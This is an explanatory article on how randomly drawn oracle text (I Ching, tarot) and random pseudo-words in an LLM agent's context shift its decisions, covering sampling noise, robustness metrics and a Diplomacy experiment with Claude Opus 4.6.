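# How randomly drawn symbolic text in context shifts LLM agent decisions

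## What random symbolic text is and how it reaches an agent's decision

Divination systems such as the I Ching and the tarot combine a random procedure with a fixed set of texts. A person casts stalks or shuffles cards, looks up the passages that match the result, and reads them as advice. A few researchers and software developers now give such readings to LLM agents, which are large language models (LLMs) that repeatedly read a situation and choose an action, often with tools or a memory. The reading contains no information about the agent's problem, but it is part of the agent's input, so it may change what the agent does.

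Chan (2026), in *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had seven instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 play a variant of the board game Diplomacy set in China's Warring States period. Players write their orders in secret, and the game carries them out simultaneously. A state wins by holding 14 of the 27 supply centres, the territories that support armies. Han, the weakest state, starts with two centres and two armies. In the first round of one game, Han's agent received the state of the board, its legal orders, and a notice that it had cast the yarrow stalks and received Hexagram 6, "Conflict". The accompanying judgment advises the reader to stop halfway, seek counsel from someone of moral stature and take no risks. An instruction headed "MANDATE" followed, requiring the agent to work out, before giving orders, which aspect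 of its situation the hexagram illuminated, how the changing line bore on its choices, and what counsel followed for this round. Because the hexagram was drawn at random, the same agent could have received Hexagram 11, "Peace", on the same board.

### From context to action

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Claude models, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The context is all the text the model reads before it produces an answer or action. Han's context held a persona, lessons from earlier games, the board, messages from other states, the legal orders and the hexagram. The model uses the context to compute a score for every token that could come next. Software converts these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. That token joins the context and the computation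 runs again. The model writes an order to move an army this way, one token at a time, usually after some sentences of written reasoning.

Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. As Real Python explains, the software divides each score by the temperature before it converts scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose only two continuations are possible, "hold" with a score of 2 and "move" with a score of 1. The model picks "hold" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. An explainer from the University of New Mexico compares the low setting to a cold physical system, which tends to stay in its lowest-energy state.

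Text in the context acts earlier, by changing the scores themselves. If some phrase in the hexagram raised the score of "move" from 1 to 2.5, the model at temperature 1 would move 62% of the time. Temperature can't produce that reversal, because it changes how strongly the top token dominates but leaves the tokens in the same order.

Users also can't turn the randomness off completely. Setting the temperature to zero does not make results fully deterministic, and according to Real Python, Anthropic's interface rejects any value other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say that setting the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. A single run of an agent is therefore one sample of what it might have done.

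The transformer architecture that LLMs are based on has no step that removes irrelevant text beforehand. As Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains, it lets every token attend to every other, so *n* tokens form *n*² pairwise relationships. Training may well lead a model to give the word "Conflict" very little weight when it computes an order for an army, but how little has to be measured.

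The same article defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". In Han's loop, the agent observes the board, reasons in writing and issues orders, and then the game engine resolves everyone's orders and returns a new board. A coding agent instead runs a command and reads the output. In both cases, the results of one step enter the context of the next, often with notes the agent has stored outside the context. A passage present in one round can therefore affect later rounds in which it no longer appears. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026), which studies how models answer questions preceded by unrelated text, warns that one shifted step in an agent may trigger an irreversible action or spread through later decisions.

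### How the draws work

The I Ching is a Chinese classic organised around 64 hexagrams. A hexagram is a stack of six lines, each either broken (yin) or solid (yang), and each of the 2⁶ = 64 possible stacks has a name, a judgment and commentary. The diviner builds the figure from the bottom line up. In the yarrow-stalk method she sets aside one of fifty stalks, divides the other forty-nine into two piles, counts the stalks off in fours, and repeats the count until the remainders give a number from 6 to 9. The numbers have unequal odds:

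| Number | Line | Yarrow stalks | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | yin, changing into yang | 1/16 | 2/16 |
| 7 | yang, stable | 5/16 | 6/16 |
| 8 | yin, stable | 7/16 | 6/16 |
| 9 | yang, changing into yin | 3/16 | 2/16 |

Changing lines have their own commentary, and flipping them produces a second hexagram to consult. Han cast Hexagram 6 with lines 4 and 6 changing. Under the yarrow odds, that exact result occurs about once in 1,500 consultations, regardless of what is on the board.

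A tarot deck has 78 cards, 22 in the Major Arcana and 56 in the Minor Arcana. The reader shuffles the deck and deals cards into a spread, a layout where each position represents an aspect of the question. A card that lands upside down ("reversed") has a different meaning. Chan used three positions for the situation, the hidden influence and the recommended posture. One of Han's spreads was the Three of Swords reversed, the Ace of Pentacles and the Four of Cups, and the prompt gave each card a meaning and a one-word posture (retreat, hold, observe). Drawing three cards from a full deck, with reversals, allows about 3.65 million ordered spreads.

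Readings of this kind are also used outside the laboratory. The security firm Trail of Bits publishes *Let Fate Decide*, a plug-in for the coding agent Claude Code. When a user makes a vague request or leaves the choice to the agent ("whatever", "you pick"), the agent runs a script that uses a cryptographic source of randomness to deal 36 cards over the twelve houses of the zodiac. The agent then works the interpretation of the cards into its plan.

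### What counts as drawn text

Drawn text is meaningful text that a random process picks without regard to the agent's situation. Because the text has meaning, a reader can relate it to that situation. An oracle reading is drawn text presented as advice.

The first property is that the text is statistically independent of the situation: P(text | situation) = P(text). Someone who sees only Han's hexagram learns nothing about where Qin's armies stand. Independent text can still favour one kind of advice. Chan classes 58% of the tarot cards as leaning towards defence, so a fair draw from that deck produces cautious advice more often than not, whether the position is strong or hopeless.

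The text's meaning is harder to define, because some of it comes from the reader. In six of Chan's games, a configuration change left the hexagram's name and text blank, and the agent filled the gap from its training, expanding "Hexagram 18" into "Gu/Decay". The number 18 would have meant almost nothing to a reader who didn't know the I Ching. Oracle texts are also vague enough to fit almost any situation. In *Divination by Prompt*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse practice, in which people on Chinese social media ask LLMs to tell their fortunes. Users often defended a reading as accurate because it matched their own biography, which is consistent with the Barnum effect, the tendency to accept a general description as a personal one. An agent told to connect a hexagram to its board can likewise usually find a connection.

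Four other kinds of text can sit in the same place in the context:

| Text | Who or what picks it | Depends on the situation? | Has meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn text ("Conflict") | a random process | no | yes |
| Random characters | a random process | no | no |
| Persona or instruction ("be cooperative") | a designer, who wants the agent to obey it | sometimes | yes |
| Relevant evidence (Qin holds three centres) | the state of the world | yes | yes |
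| Malicious injected text | an attacker with an aim | as the attacker chooses | usually |

Random characters are a useful comparison for hexagrams. Zhang and colleagues built pseudo-words of three to eight random lowercase letters, discarding strings that are common in English. Even these shifted a model's answers on a small fraction of questions. A hexagram's effect can therefore be attributed to its meaning only if it is larger than, or different in kind from, the effect of gibberish of the same length.

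A persona's designer states the behaviour they want, whereas an agent given a hexagram must interpret it to decide how to behave. Chan treats this interpretation as the essential difference. The MANDATE is an ordinary instruction to think about the hexagram, and it stays the same from round to round while the hexagram changes. Han's agent obeys the MANDATE by interpreting the hexagram, whatever orders the agent then gives. An oracle prompt therefore differs from a bare prompt in two ways, since it adds both the drawn passage and the instruction to think about it.

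Malicious text is meant to produce a particular action, and an attacker can search for the words most likely to do so. Readings drawn from a shuffled deck have no such target, so a model's resistance to them would be poor evidence of its resistance to attack.

### Hard cases

A developer might include a quotation in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of an agent's context. If the software picks a new quotation from a file at each start, the quotation is drawn text. If the developer chose a single line about boldness because she liked its tone, it works as a mild persona. A reader couldn't tell the two apart from the words alone. Mixed cases are probably common. For example, a quotation picked at random from a file of only bold quotations is drawn text, but every possible pick favors boldness.

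An unrelated web page is drawn text only if it was picked at random. Zhang and colleagues, for example, sampled such pages and placed them before exam questions. A page that a search tool returns by mistake is not drawn text, because the agent wrote the query for its task. Such a page may be useless and still share names, topics or figures with the problem. It is a distractor, meaning any text that is irrelevant to the task and may still change the answer. The distinction matters for experiments because a page that resembles the problem may well mislead an agent more than a completely unrelated one.

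The tarot card labeled "Posture: retreat" reads like an order, but it is still random text, because the shuffle was just as likely to deal it to a state about to win. The advice may be right, but only by chance. With the label, the agent can see what the card recommends without having to interpret it. The hexagrams in Chan's experiment had no such labels, so any comparison of tarot with the I Ching there is partly a comparison of direct advice with indirect advice.

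An agent can also make the draw depend on the user's problem. Trail of Bits forbids the agent to invent cards when the script fails and allows only one draw per decision. Both rules keep the card independent of the problem. A model that makes up "random" cards does so with the problem in its context, and an agent that redraws until it is satisfied has selected the card for its fit. Stored notes about a random draw lose independence too, because they depend on what happened afterward. After one game, Han's agent recorded that Hexagram 14, "Great Possession", had appeared at the start and that Han had then failed to secure any possession at all.

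### The decision distribution

Han's army at Zheng could hold or move to any of five neighbouring territories in that first round, and the army at Shangdang could hold or move to any of four. Leaving aside orders to support other units, that makes 30 combinations. The agent has some probability of choosing each one, and those probabilities form its decision distribution:

$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{situation}, \text{text})$$

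The text's effect is how far this distribution moves when only the text changes. An agent that used only information relevant to its problem would show no movement, because randomly drawn text contains none. Movement isn't always a fault, since a random push does no harm between equally good moves and can help against an opponent who predicts the agent's moves. Measuring the effect takes many runs, because repeated sampling gives somewhat different results even when the context is unchanged, and this variation is called the noise floor.

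"Only the text changes" covers two comparisons, one between a reading and no reading and one between different readings. Suppose Han's agent holds in 50% of runs without an oracle, 70% after a cautious hexagram and 30% after a bold one. If both hexagrams are equally common, the average with an oracle is still 50%, and an experimenter who looked only at the average would conclude that the oracle does nothing. Alternatively, any reading might raise the rate to 60%, whatever its content, in which case comparing readings would show no difference.

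Asking the agent whether the text mattered is a poor substitute for either comparison. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) describes a test that deletes one word from the context, checks whether the model's output changes, and separately asks the model whether the deletion would change it. For some words, the output changed even though the model predicted it would not.

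A shift in the distribution also leaves open how the text produced it. There are six candidate routes, and several can operate at once:

- Distraction: the extra text interferes with the work on the task, and the agent overlooks a threat or miscounts an army.
- Anchoring: a number in the reading, such as the 6 of Hexagram 6, pulls a later numerical estimate towards itself.
- Priming: the theme or mood of the passage, grief or conflict for example, tilts the choice without recommending anything.
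- Content-following: the agent does what the text's meaning recommends, and retreats because the card's label is "retreat".
- Longer deliberation: the order to interpret makes the agent write more before it acts, and the added reasoning leads to a different move whichever passage came up.
- Memory: the agent stores a lesson framed by the reading and meets it again in later games, when the original text is gone.

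## Telling a real shift from sampling noise

Suppose that Han's agent, with no hexagram in its prompt, holds its army at Zheng in 70% of runs and moves it in the other 30%. Two runs on that same prompt then give different orders 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). So an experimenter who runs the agent once without a hexagram and once with one, and sees a hold turn into a move, has learned almost nothing about the hexagram's effect. She has to compare many runs with the hexagram against many without it, and the difference between the two groups has to be larger than sampling noise alone would be likely to produce.

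### Why identical prompts give different answers

Most of the variation comes from the random draw of each token. An experimenter who runs the model on her own hardware can repeat the same draws by fixing the random seed. Some variation also comes from the arithmetic, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that this requires a different fix.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains the cause. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in a batch, and its software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The scores that a model computes for Han's next token therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are using the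 server. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one scores higher.

The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to a version of the software whose output did not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

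A small split like this can grow more in an agent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified, ten times in each of twelve configurations, for a total of 60,000 runs. Within each configuration, the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten passes. Even at temperature zero, one agent still solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst pass and 25.2% in its best. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and each then continued from its own text towards a different solution.

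The noise is also very uneven across situations. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical runs of a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, on 32 test points for coding agents. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But the agent passed 15 of the test points in every run, failed one in every run, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others.

### The noise floor in numbers

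Take a question that a model answers correctly half the time, and ask it 20 times with some added text and 20 times without. If the text does nothing, the expected absolute difference between the two success rates is still about 0.13. The two groups tie exactly in only one experiment out of eight, and in about one out of twelve they differ by 30 points or more. For a true success rate *p* and *n* runs in each group, the expected difference is roughly

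$$E|\text{difference}| \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

The noise floor falls to about 0.05 for a question that the model gets right 95% of the time, and to zero for one it always gets right. Noise is therefore greatest when the agent's decision is a close call. Halving the floor takes four times as many runs, so going from 20 to 80 runs per group lowers it from 0.13 to 0.06.

The noise floor remains however many questions are added. Chance pushes some differences up and others down, so they cancel when averaged with their signs, but taking absolute values makes them all count as positive. Averaging absolute differences over 500 questions will therefore show an apparent effect even for a text that had none, unless the experimenter estimates the floor and subtracts it.

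### Random letters in front of exam questions

Zhang and colleagues made this correction in *The Illusion of Robustness*. They built ten contexts out of random pseudo-words, each 10,000 tokens long (about 21,000 characters), and placed one at a time in an extra message before a question. The questions came from four benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects
- GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions, also multiple-choice
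- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), very hard questions with open answers
- SimpleQA Verified, short factual questions

The experimenters used 190 questions from GPQA and 500 from each of the others. Eight models answered every question 20 times with no context and 20 times with context, twice after each of the ten contexts, all at temperature 1. The experimenters switched off reasoning, the working a model writes before its answer, or set it to the lowest level for models that didn't allow that.

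Write $s_{ij}$ for the probability that a model answers question *i* correctly after context *j*, and $s_{i0}$ for the probability with no context. With *M* contexts, the change on question *i* is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}$$

The average of $\Delta_i$ over all *N* questions is the ordinary change in accuracy. Instability averages the size of the changes and ignores their direction:

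$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

Worst-tail Degradation is the average loss on the *K*% of questions that suffered most. With the changes sorted from the most negative upwards, and *m* equal to *K*% of *N* rounded up,

$$\mathcal{W}_K = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \Delta_{(\ell)}$$

Zhang and colleagues set *K* to 10. Suppose a test has ten questions, and some added text raises the success rate on one of them from 0.5 to 0.9, lowers it on another from 0.9 to 0.5, and leaves the other eight unchanged. Average accuracy stays the same, but Instability is 0.08 and Worst-tail Degradation is 0.4.

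Chance inflates both measures. Instability uses absolute values, and Worst-tail Degradation picks out the questions that did worst, some of which were simply unlucky. To estimate the inflation, the experimenters ran a pretend experiment on the no-context answers alone. For each question they drew a pretend baseline group and ten pretend context groups from the same 20 answers, with replacement (a procedure known as a bootstrap), and then computed both measures as if the groups came from different conditions. No added text separates these groups, so whatever difference appears is noise. They averaged 1,000 such experiments to get the floors $\eta$ and subtracted them from the observed values:

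$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{adj}} = \hat{\mathcal{I}} - \eta_{\mathcal{I}} \qquad \mathcal{W}_{K,\text{adj}} = \hat{\mathcal{W}}_K - \eta_{\mathcal{W}_K}$$

GPT-5.5 had a raw Instability of 4.6% on MMLU-Pro, of which 2.2 points were sampling noise. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, noise made up 5.3 of 6.6 points, so the raw figure is about five times the corrected one.

Subtracting a floor is still a rough method because it can take away too much. If a question has a true drop of 50 points, noise makes the measured drop larger about as often as smaller, so it adds almost nothing to the question's average absolute change. As a check, Zhang and colleagues used half of the answers to choose the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss, so the noise that affected the choice did not affect the measurement. These losses were larger than the floor-corrected ones in 31 of the 32 combinations of model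 and benchmark, which suggests that the corrected figures for the worst tail are, if anything, a bit low.

The table gives the largest value that each model reached on any of the four benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Model | Change in average accuracy (either direction) | Adjusted Instability | Adjusted Worst-tail Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 26.2 |
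| GPT-4.1 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 1.1 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8.5 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

Random letters moved GPT-5.5's average accuracy by at most 0.9 points, but on one benchmark its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell 12 points. Mistral Large 3 lost 53 points on the worst-affected tenth of GPQA. Gains on other questions offset most of these losses in the average, and the most improved and most degraded tenths together account for 88.3% of all the absolute change. Gemini's 13.6% differs because much of it is a one-sided gain. Its accuracy on GPQA rose 8.5 points from 57.2% after it read gibberish.

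The differences between individual answers can be slight. When asked for 22/2 + 9, GPT-5.4 first named the option "19" both with and without the random letters. Without them, it worked out that 11 + 9 is 20 while explaining its answer, and switched to the right option. With them, it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. On another question, about which vowel in a list has no vertical axis of symmetry, the model correctly chose E with the letters but chose Z, which isn't a vowel, without them.

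The affected questions differ from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' per-question changes averaged 0.00. Noise pulls measured correlations towards zero, but not by enough to explain this result. When Zhang and colleagues split each model's answers into halves, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73, so the pattern within a model is fairly repeatable. A true correlation of 0.30 between models would therefore have measured at least 0.22.

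The questions most sensitive to context are also hard to identify in advance. Ambiguous wording didn't predict which answers GPT-5.4 would change. Questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong without any context tended to shift somewhat more (a correlation of 0.21), though not in any particular direction. If the same holds for agents, irrelevant text will mostly matter where the agent was already uncertain, which is also where sampling noise is highest.

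### What makes the shift larger or smaller

Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 random vocabulary tokens, random web pages, and a history of 20 other benchmark questions with its answers. All three changed how it answered. The question history produced the most Instability, perhaps because it looks most like the task. Meaningful text wasn't consistently more disruptive than gibberish. Of the four types of text, the pseudo-words caused the highest Worst-tail Degradation on MMLU-Pro and the lowest on SimpleQA. The questions affected by each type partly overlapped, with an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro.

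Ten tokens of pseudo-words, only a few "words", caused a measurable shift. GPT-5.4's worst-tail losses kept growing as the context lengthened from 10 to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. Length also changed which questions shifted. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. A test may therefore identify the wrong cases as fragile if its filler differs in length from the text the agent will see in use.

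Letting a model reason before it answers helps considerably. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, its Instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3% to 1.3% and its Worst-tail Degradation from 19.7% to 6.4%. GPT-5.4 improved sharply when its reasoning effort was raised from none to low, but raising it from medium to high did not reduce the worst-tail losses further. High reasoning effort mostly eliminated arithmetic slips, but the model still sometimes answered a different question from the one asked or applied the wrong rule.

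However, irrelevant text can also reduce the amount of reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five reasoning models on the same problems alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, after an unrelated problem earlier in the conversation, or alongside a second problem. The models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens when the problem didn't stand alone. Gemini 3 Flash had that 74% reduction on GPQA and lost less than a percentage point of accuracy, but gpt-oss-120b reasoned about two thirds less after the Shakespeare, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%.

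In the traces that Rodionov and colleagues examined, the reasoning was shorter mostly because the model did less checking after its first candidate answer. They removed the last 64 tokens of some nearly finished traces from Qwen3-32B and had the model continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the prompt held only the problem, and in 46% when the prompt also held 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The reasoning up to that point was the same, so the extra text itself made the model stop sooner. The effect varies by model. In the pseudo-word experiment, gpt-oss-120b at high effort wrote about 20% fewer reasoning tokens after the random letters, but GPT-5.4 wrote about 10% more.

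Longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy when the irrelevant text looks useful. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) sorted five answers to each question by length. With distractors that closely resembled real evidence, the longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark. This could partly be because a confused model writes more. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), though, one setup controlled the amount of reasoning, and Claude Opus 4 dropped from near-perfect scores without reasoning to around 80% with extended thinking on simple counting tasks with distractors. Random letters give a model little to reason about, which may be why thinking helps against them. An oracle reading is harder to classify, because it is irrelevant to the board but comes with an instruction to treat it as relevant.

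The further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant seems to make it more sensitive. Worst-tail Degradation rose from 13.7% in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B to 21.3% in the finished one, and from 24.5% to 40.7% for Gemma 4 12B. Zhang and colleagues ran these smaller models themselves, so they could read the probability of the correct option directly and had no sampling noise to subtract. This works when the answer is a single letter, but it is much less practical for an agent that writes several sentences and then a set of orders.

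### From exam answers to an agent's actions

Both measures record only whether the model gave the right answer to an exam question, so neither changes when the model switches from one wrong option to another. For Han's agent, holding and advancing may be equally defensible, so an experimenter has to compare the orders themselves. Chan compared Han's orders across control runs and found a noise floor of 0.294 on a scale from 0 (identical orders) to 1.

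Instability also averages over the ten contexts before it takes the absolute value. If one context made a model more likely to answer correctly and another made it less likely, the two effects would cancel inside $\Delta_i$. This is a minor problem with gibberish, where nobody expects one string of letters to differ much from another, but it would be a serious one with a mix of bold and cautious hexagrams. Detecting such effects takes far more than two answers per context.

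The pseudo-words contain no advice, so they can't be used to test whether a model follows advice. The comparison condition had no extra message, so part of the shift may come from having any extra message before the question, rather than from the random letters. Each question is also a single step, whereas an agent's small shifts can add up or cancel out over a long task. The effect may also be shrinking, as GPT-5.5 was steadier than GPT-5.4 on three of the four benchmarks.

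### What counts as one observation

Answers to the same question resemble each other, so 20 answers to each of 500 questions provide less evidence about how a model handles exam questions than 10,000 independent answers would. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends averaging the answers to each question and computing the error from those averages. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, errors that account for the grouping of answers by question can be more than three times as large as errors that ignore it. Zhang and colleagues accounted for the grouping in their confidence intervals by resampling whole questions together with all their answers.

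Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, coined the term "pseudoreplication" for the mistake of testing for an effect when nobody repeated the treatment independently, however many measurements there are. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends finding the level at which the experiment independently redraws its conditions and counting the units at that level.

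When an agent has no memory, each run on a given board is independent, so 20 runs give 20 independent observations of that board. With shared memory, earlier games influence later ones. Suppose Yan wins the first game of a campaign by luck, and all seven agents store lessons about it. They read those lessons in the second game, write new ones, and carry both into the third. That lucky win can affect the rest of the campaign, and a second campaign with the same prompts might have gone differently. Each campaign therefore counts as one independent observation. Chan ran each condition's ten or eleven games as a single campaign, so a difference between two conditions could also be due to chance differences in how their campaigns developed.

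Statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect, for which *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard formula:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(n-1)$$

Here *n* is the number of observations in a group and $\rho$ is the correlation between observations in the same group. Ten games with a correlation of 0.3 have a design effect of 3.7, so they carry about as much information as 2.7 independent games. If the correlation is 1, they count as one game. With only one campaign per condition, nobody can estimate $\rho$ properly, because there is no second campaign to compare with the first.

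Agents that talk to each other raise the same problem. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave groups of eight copies of one model private briefs about a budget and had them discuss it for 30 rounds. Each copy filled in an unrelated ten-item personality questionnaire before and after the discussion. Summed over five personality traits, the answers drifted about 0.9 points more than those of copies that had the same briefs but no discussion. Copies that spent the 30 rounds writing alone drifted almost as much as those that talked, so an agent's own accumulated text may account for most of the effect. The correlation between copies in the same group was small, at most 0.13, but treating the eight as independent would still overstate the effective sample size by a factor of up to 1.91.

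Zheng and colleagues therefore treat each group as one observation and compare groups with a permutation test, which counts how many ways of reassigning the condition labels would give a difference at least as large as the real one. The number of groups limits how small the *p*-value can be. With three campaigns with an oracle and three without, there are 20 possible assignments, so the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is 0.10. With four of each, there are 70 assignments and the smallest value is 0.03. With one of each, the *p*-value is always 1, however many games each campaign contains.

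## Oracle readings before each move: what one agent does with them

Chan tested Han's agent in two ways. In the campaigns, the agent read an oracle every round, carried lessons from game to game and faced six other agents. In a smaller test added later, it received fixed board positions, with no memory or live opponents, and Chan repeated each request eight times. Han played very differently across campaigns, but Chan ran only one campaign per prompt, so luck may explain part of the difference. The oracles changed little in the repeated test, which is much better controlled.

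### The game and the four prompts

Besides the supply centres, the map has 19 corridors that armies pass through. If no state reaches the winning number of centres within 20 rounds, the state holding the most centres wins. Battles follow fixed rules without dice, so the only randomness in a game comes from the models' sampling and the oracle's draws.

Chan based each agent's persona on historical texts. Qin's agent is a Legalist that attacks well but has trouble keeping its allies' trust, and Yan's is a Confucian that defends well but tends to be passive. Han's agent has adaptability as its strength, and its school is "King Wen", named after the ruler traditionally credited with arranging the hexagrams. Only Han received an oracle, and the prompts of the other six agents stayed the same throughout.

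After the board state, Han's agent read one of four passages:

| Prompt | Games | Excerpt | What the agent had to do before giving orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 11 | "What is the greatest threat to your survival this round?" | Consider this question and two more, about its neighbours and about which territory matters most |
| I Ching | 10 | "Pushing through to the end brings disaster." | State what the hexagram illuminates, how the changing line bears on its choices, and what the hexagram counsels |
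| Tarot | 10 | "Recovery from betrayal, releasing grief, lessons learned" | State how the first card reflects its position, what hidden influence it might be overlooking, and how the recommended posture guides its orders |
| Scrambled text | 10 | "great The departs, arrives the small." | The same as for the I Ching |

For the scrambled prompt, Chan shuffled the words within each sentence of a hexagram's text to keep the form of a consultation but destroy its meaning. Han should play as it did under the control prompt if the meaning of the hexagrams drove its behaviour, and as it did with the real I Ching if the form did.

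### Han's play in the campaigns

An army in Diplomacy can hold its ground, move, or support another unit, which adds strength to that unit's attack or defence. Han's orders divided as follows:

| | Control | I Ching | Tarot | Scrambled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 44.3% | 53.7% | 61.2% | 54.7% |
| Move | 45.2% | 33.2% | 19.7% | 30.0% |
| Support its own unit | 6.6% | 7.9% | 17.1% | 12.3% |
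| Support another state's unit | 3.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Written reasoning per order (characters) | 309 | 449 | 456 | 633 |

Han held more often under all three oracle prompts than under the control, and most often with tarot. Holds and support for its own units together made up 78% of Han's orders with tarot and 51% without an oracle. Chan compared the games' averages and found that tarot differed from the control in both hold rate (p = 0.008) and move rate (p = 0.0008). The I Ching's hold rate did not differ detectably from the control's (p = 0.18). These tests treated the games of a campaign as independent, which they were not, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values indicate.

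Chan calls the 44.3% in the control games a "turtle tendency", a built-in bias towards holding. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets ordinary language models play the standard game. They found that Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, also held often, in 58.9% of its orders, and suspected that models had seen too little Diplomacy strategy in training. It isn't clear that Han's holding is a bias, because a state with two armies among larger neighbours may be right to hold much of the time, and Chan had no record of good play to compare it with.

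Duffy and colleagues also measured the effect of direct orders. They rewrote Mistral-Small's instructions three times, each time more aggressively, and its hold rate fell to 45.8%, then 40.8%, then 24.1%. The last version told the model that holding meant a 0% win rate and that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". The hold rate fell by 35 percentage points in total, about twice the 17-point rise that went with tarot. The comparison is loose because the model and the map were different, but it suggests that even the largest oracle effect in Chan's campaigns is modest compared with the effect of telling a model how to play. Direct orders also helped another small model, Devstral-Small, which won 9 of 10 games as France with the most aggressive instructions and 3 of 10 with the original ones. In Chan's campaigns, Han won no games under any prompt, and it survived to the last round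 in 4 of 11 control games, 5 of 10 with the I Ching, 3 of 10 with tarot and 4 of 10 with scrambled text.

Han moved least with tarot, yet its largest holding in a game averaged 3.0 supply centres, against 2.1 to 2.5 under the other prompts (p = 0.010 across the four). Three of the five territories next to Zheng were empty supply centres at the start, so a single early move could have taken one, leaving Han with a larger holding even if it then stayed put. Chan's explanation is that the expansion provoked the neighbours, who then eliminated Han about as often as before.

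Chan also compared how Han played when it held fewer than its original two centres. Its rate of defensive orders was then 9 percentage points higher in the control games, 12 points higher with scrambled text, 2 points higher with the I Ching, and unchanged with tarot. Chan attributes the tarot result to a ceiling, since Han was already defending in 78% of its orders. He attributes the I Ching result to "equanimity", partly because Han's support for other states rose from 2.2% to 10.3% of orders when it was losing. But that support rose nearly as much in the control games, from 0.8% to 7.5%, so there is little reason to give the result a psychological label.

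The same applies to a late surge of cooperation. Near the end of games, the I Ching agent supported other states in 17.1% of its orders, compared with 7.5% for the control agent and none for the tarot agent. These percentages could come from as few as 7 orders in 41 and 3 in 40. In the second version of the paper, Chan describes Han's cooperation as too sparse to account for the larger effects Chan attributed to it in the first.

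### Citing an oracle and following it

According to Chan's first version, Han's written reasoning mentioned the hexagram for 83% of its orders and the cards for 82%. On its own, this shows only that the agent followed instructions, because the MANDATE required it to interpret the reading explicitly. It might have chosen its orders for other reasons and then described them in the oracle's vocabulary.

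Something similar happens in simpler tasks. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted models after each sentence of their reasoning and made them answer immediately, to see when the final answer was settled. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed during the reasoning in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. When the task was to choose a tool, which is closer to what an agent does, the answer almost never changed.

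Claude Opus 4.6 is a far larger model, and a Diplomacy turn is harder than a multiple-choice question, so Han's agent may well change its mind more often. Even if it doesn't, the hexagram could have shifted its initial choice directly, because it was in the context before the agent wrote its first word. Datta and colleagues' result undermines the assumption that the interpretation must have produced the order because it comes first. Interrupting Han's agent before and after it interpreted the hexagram would test that assumption.

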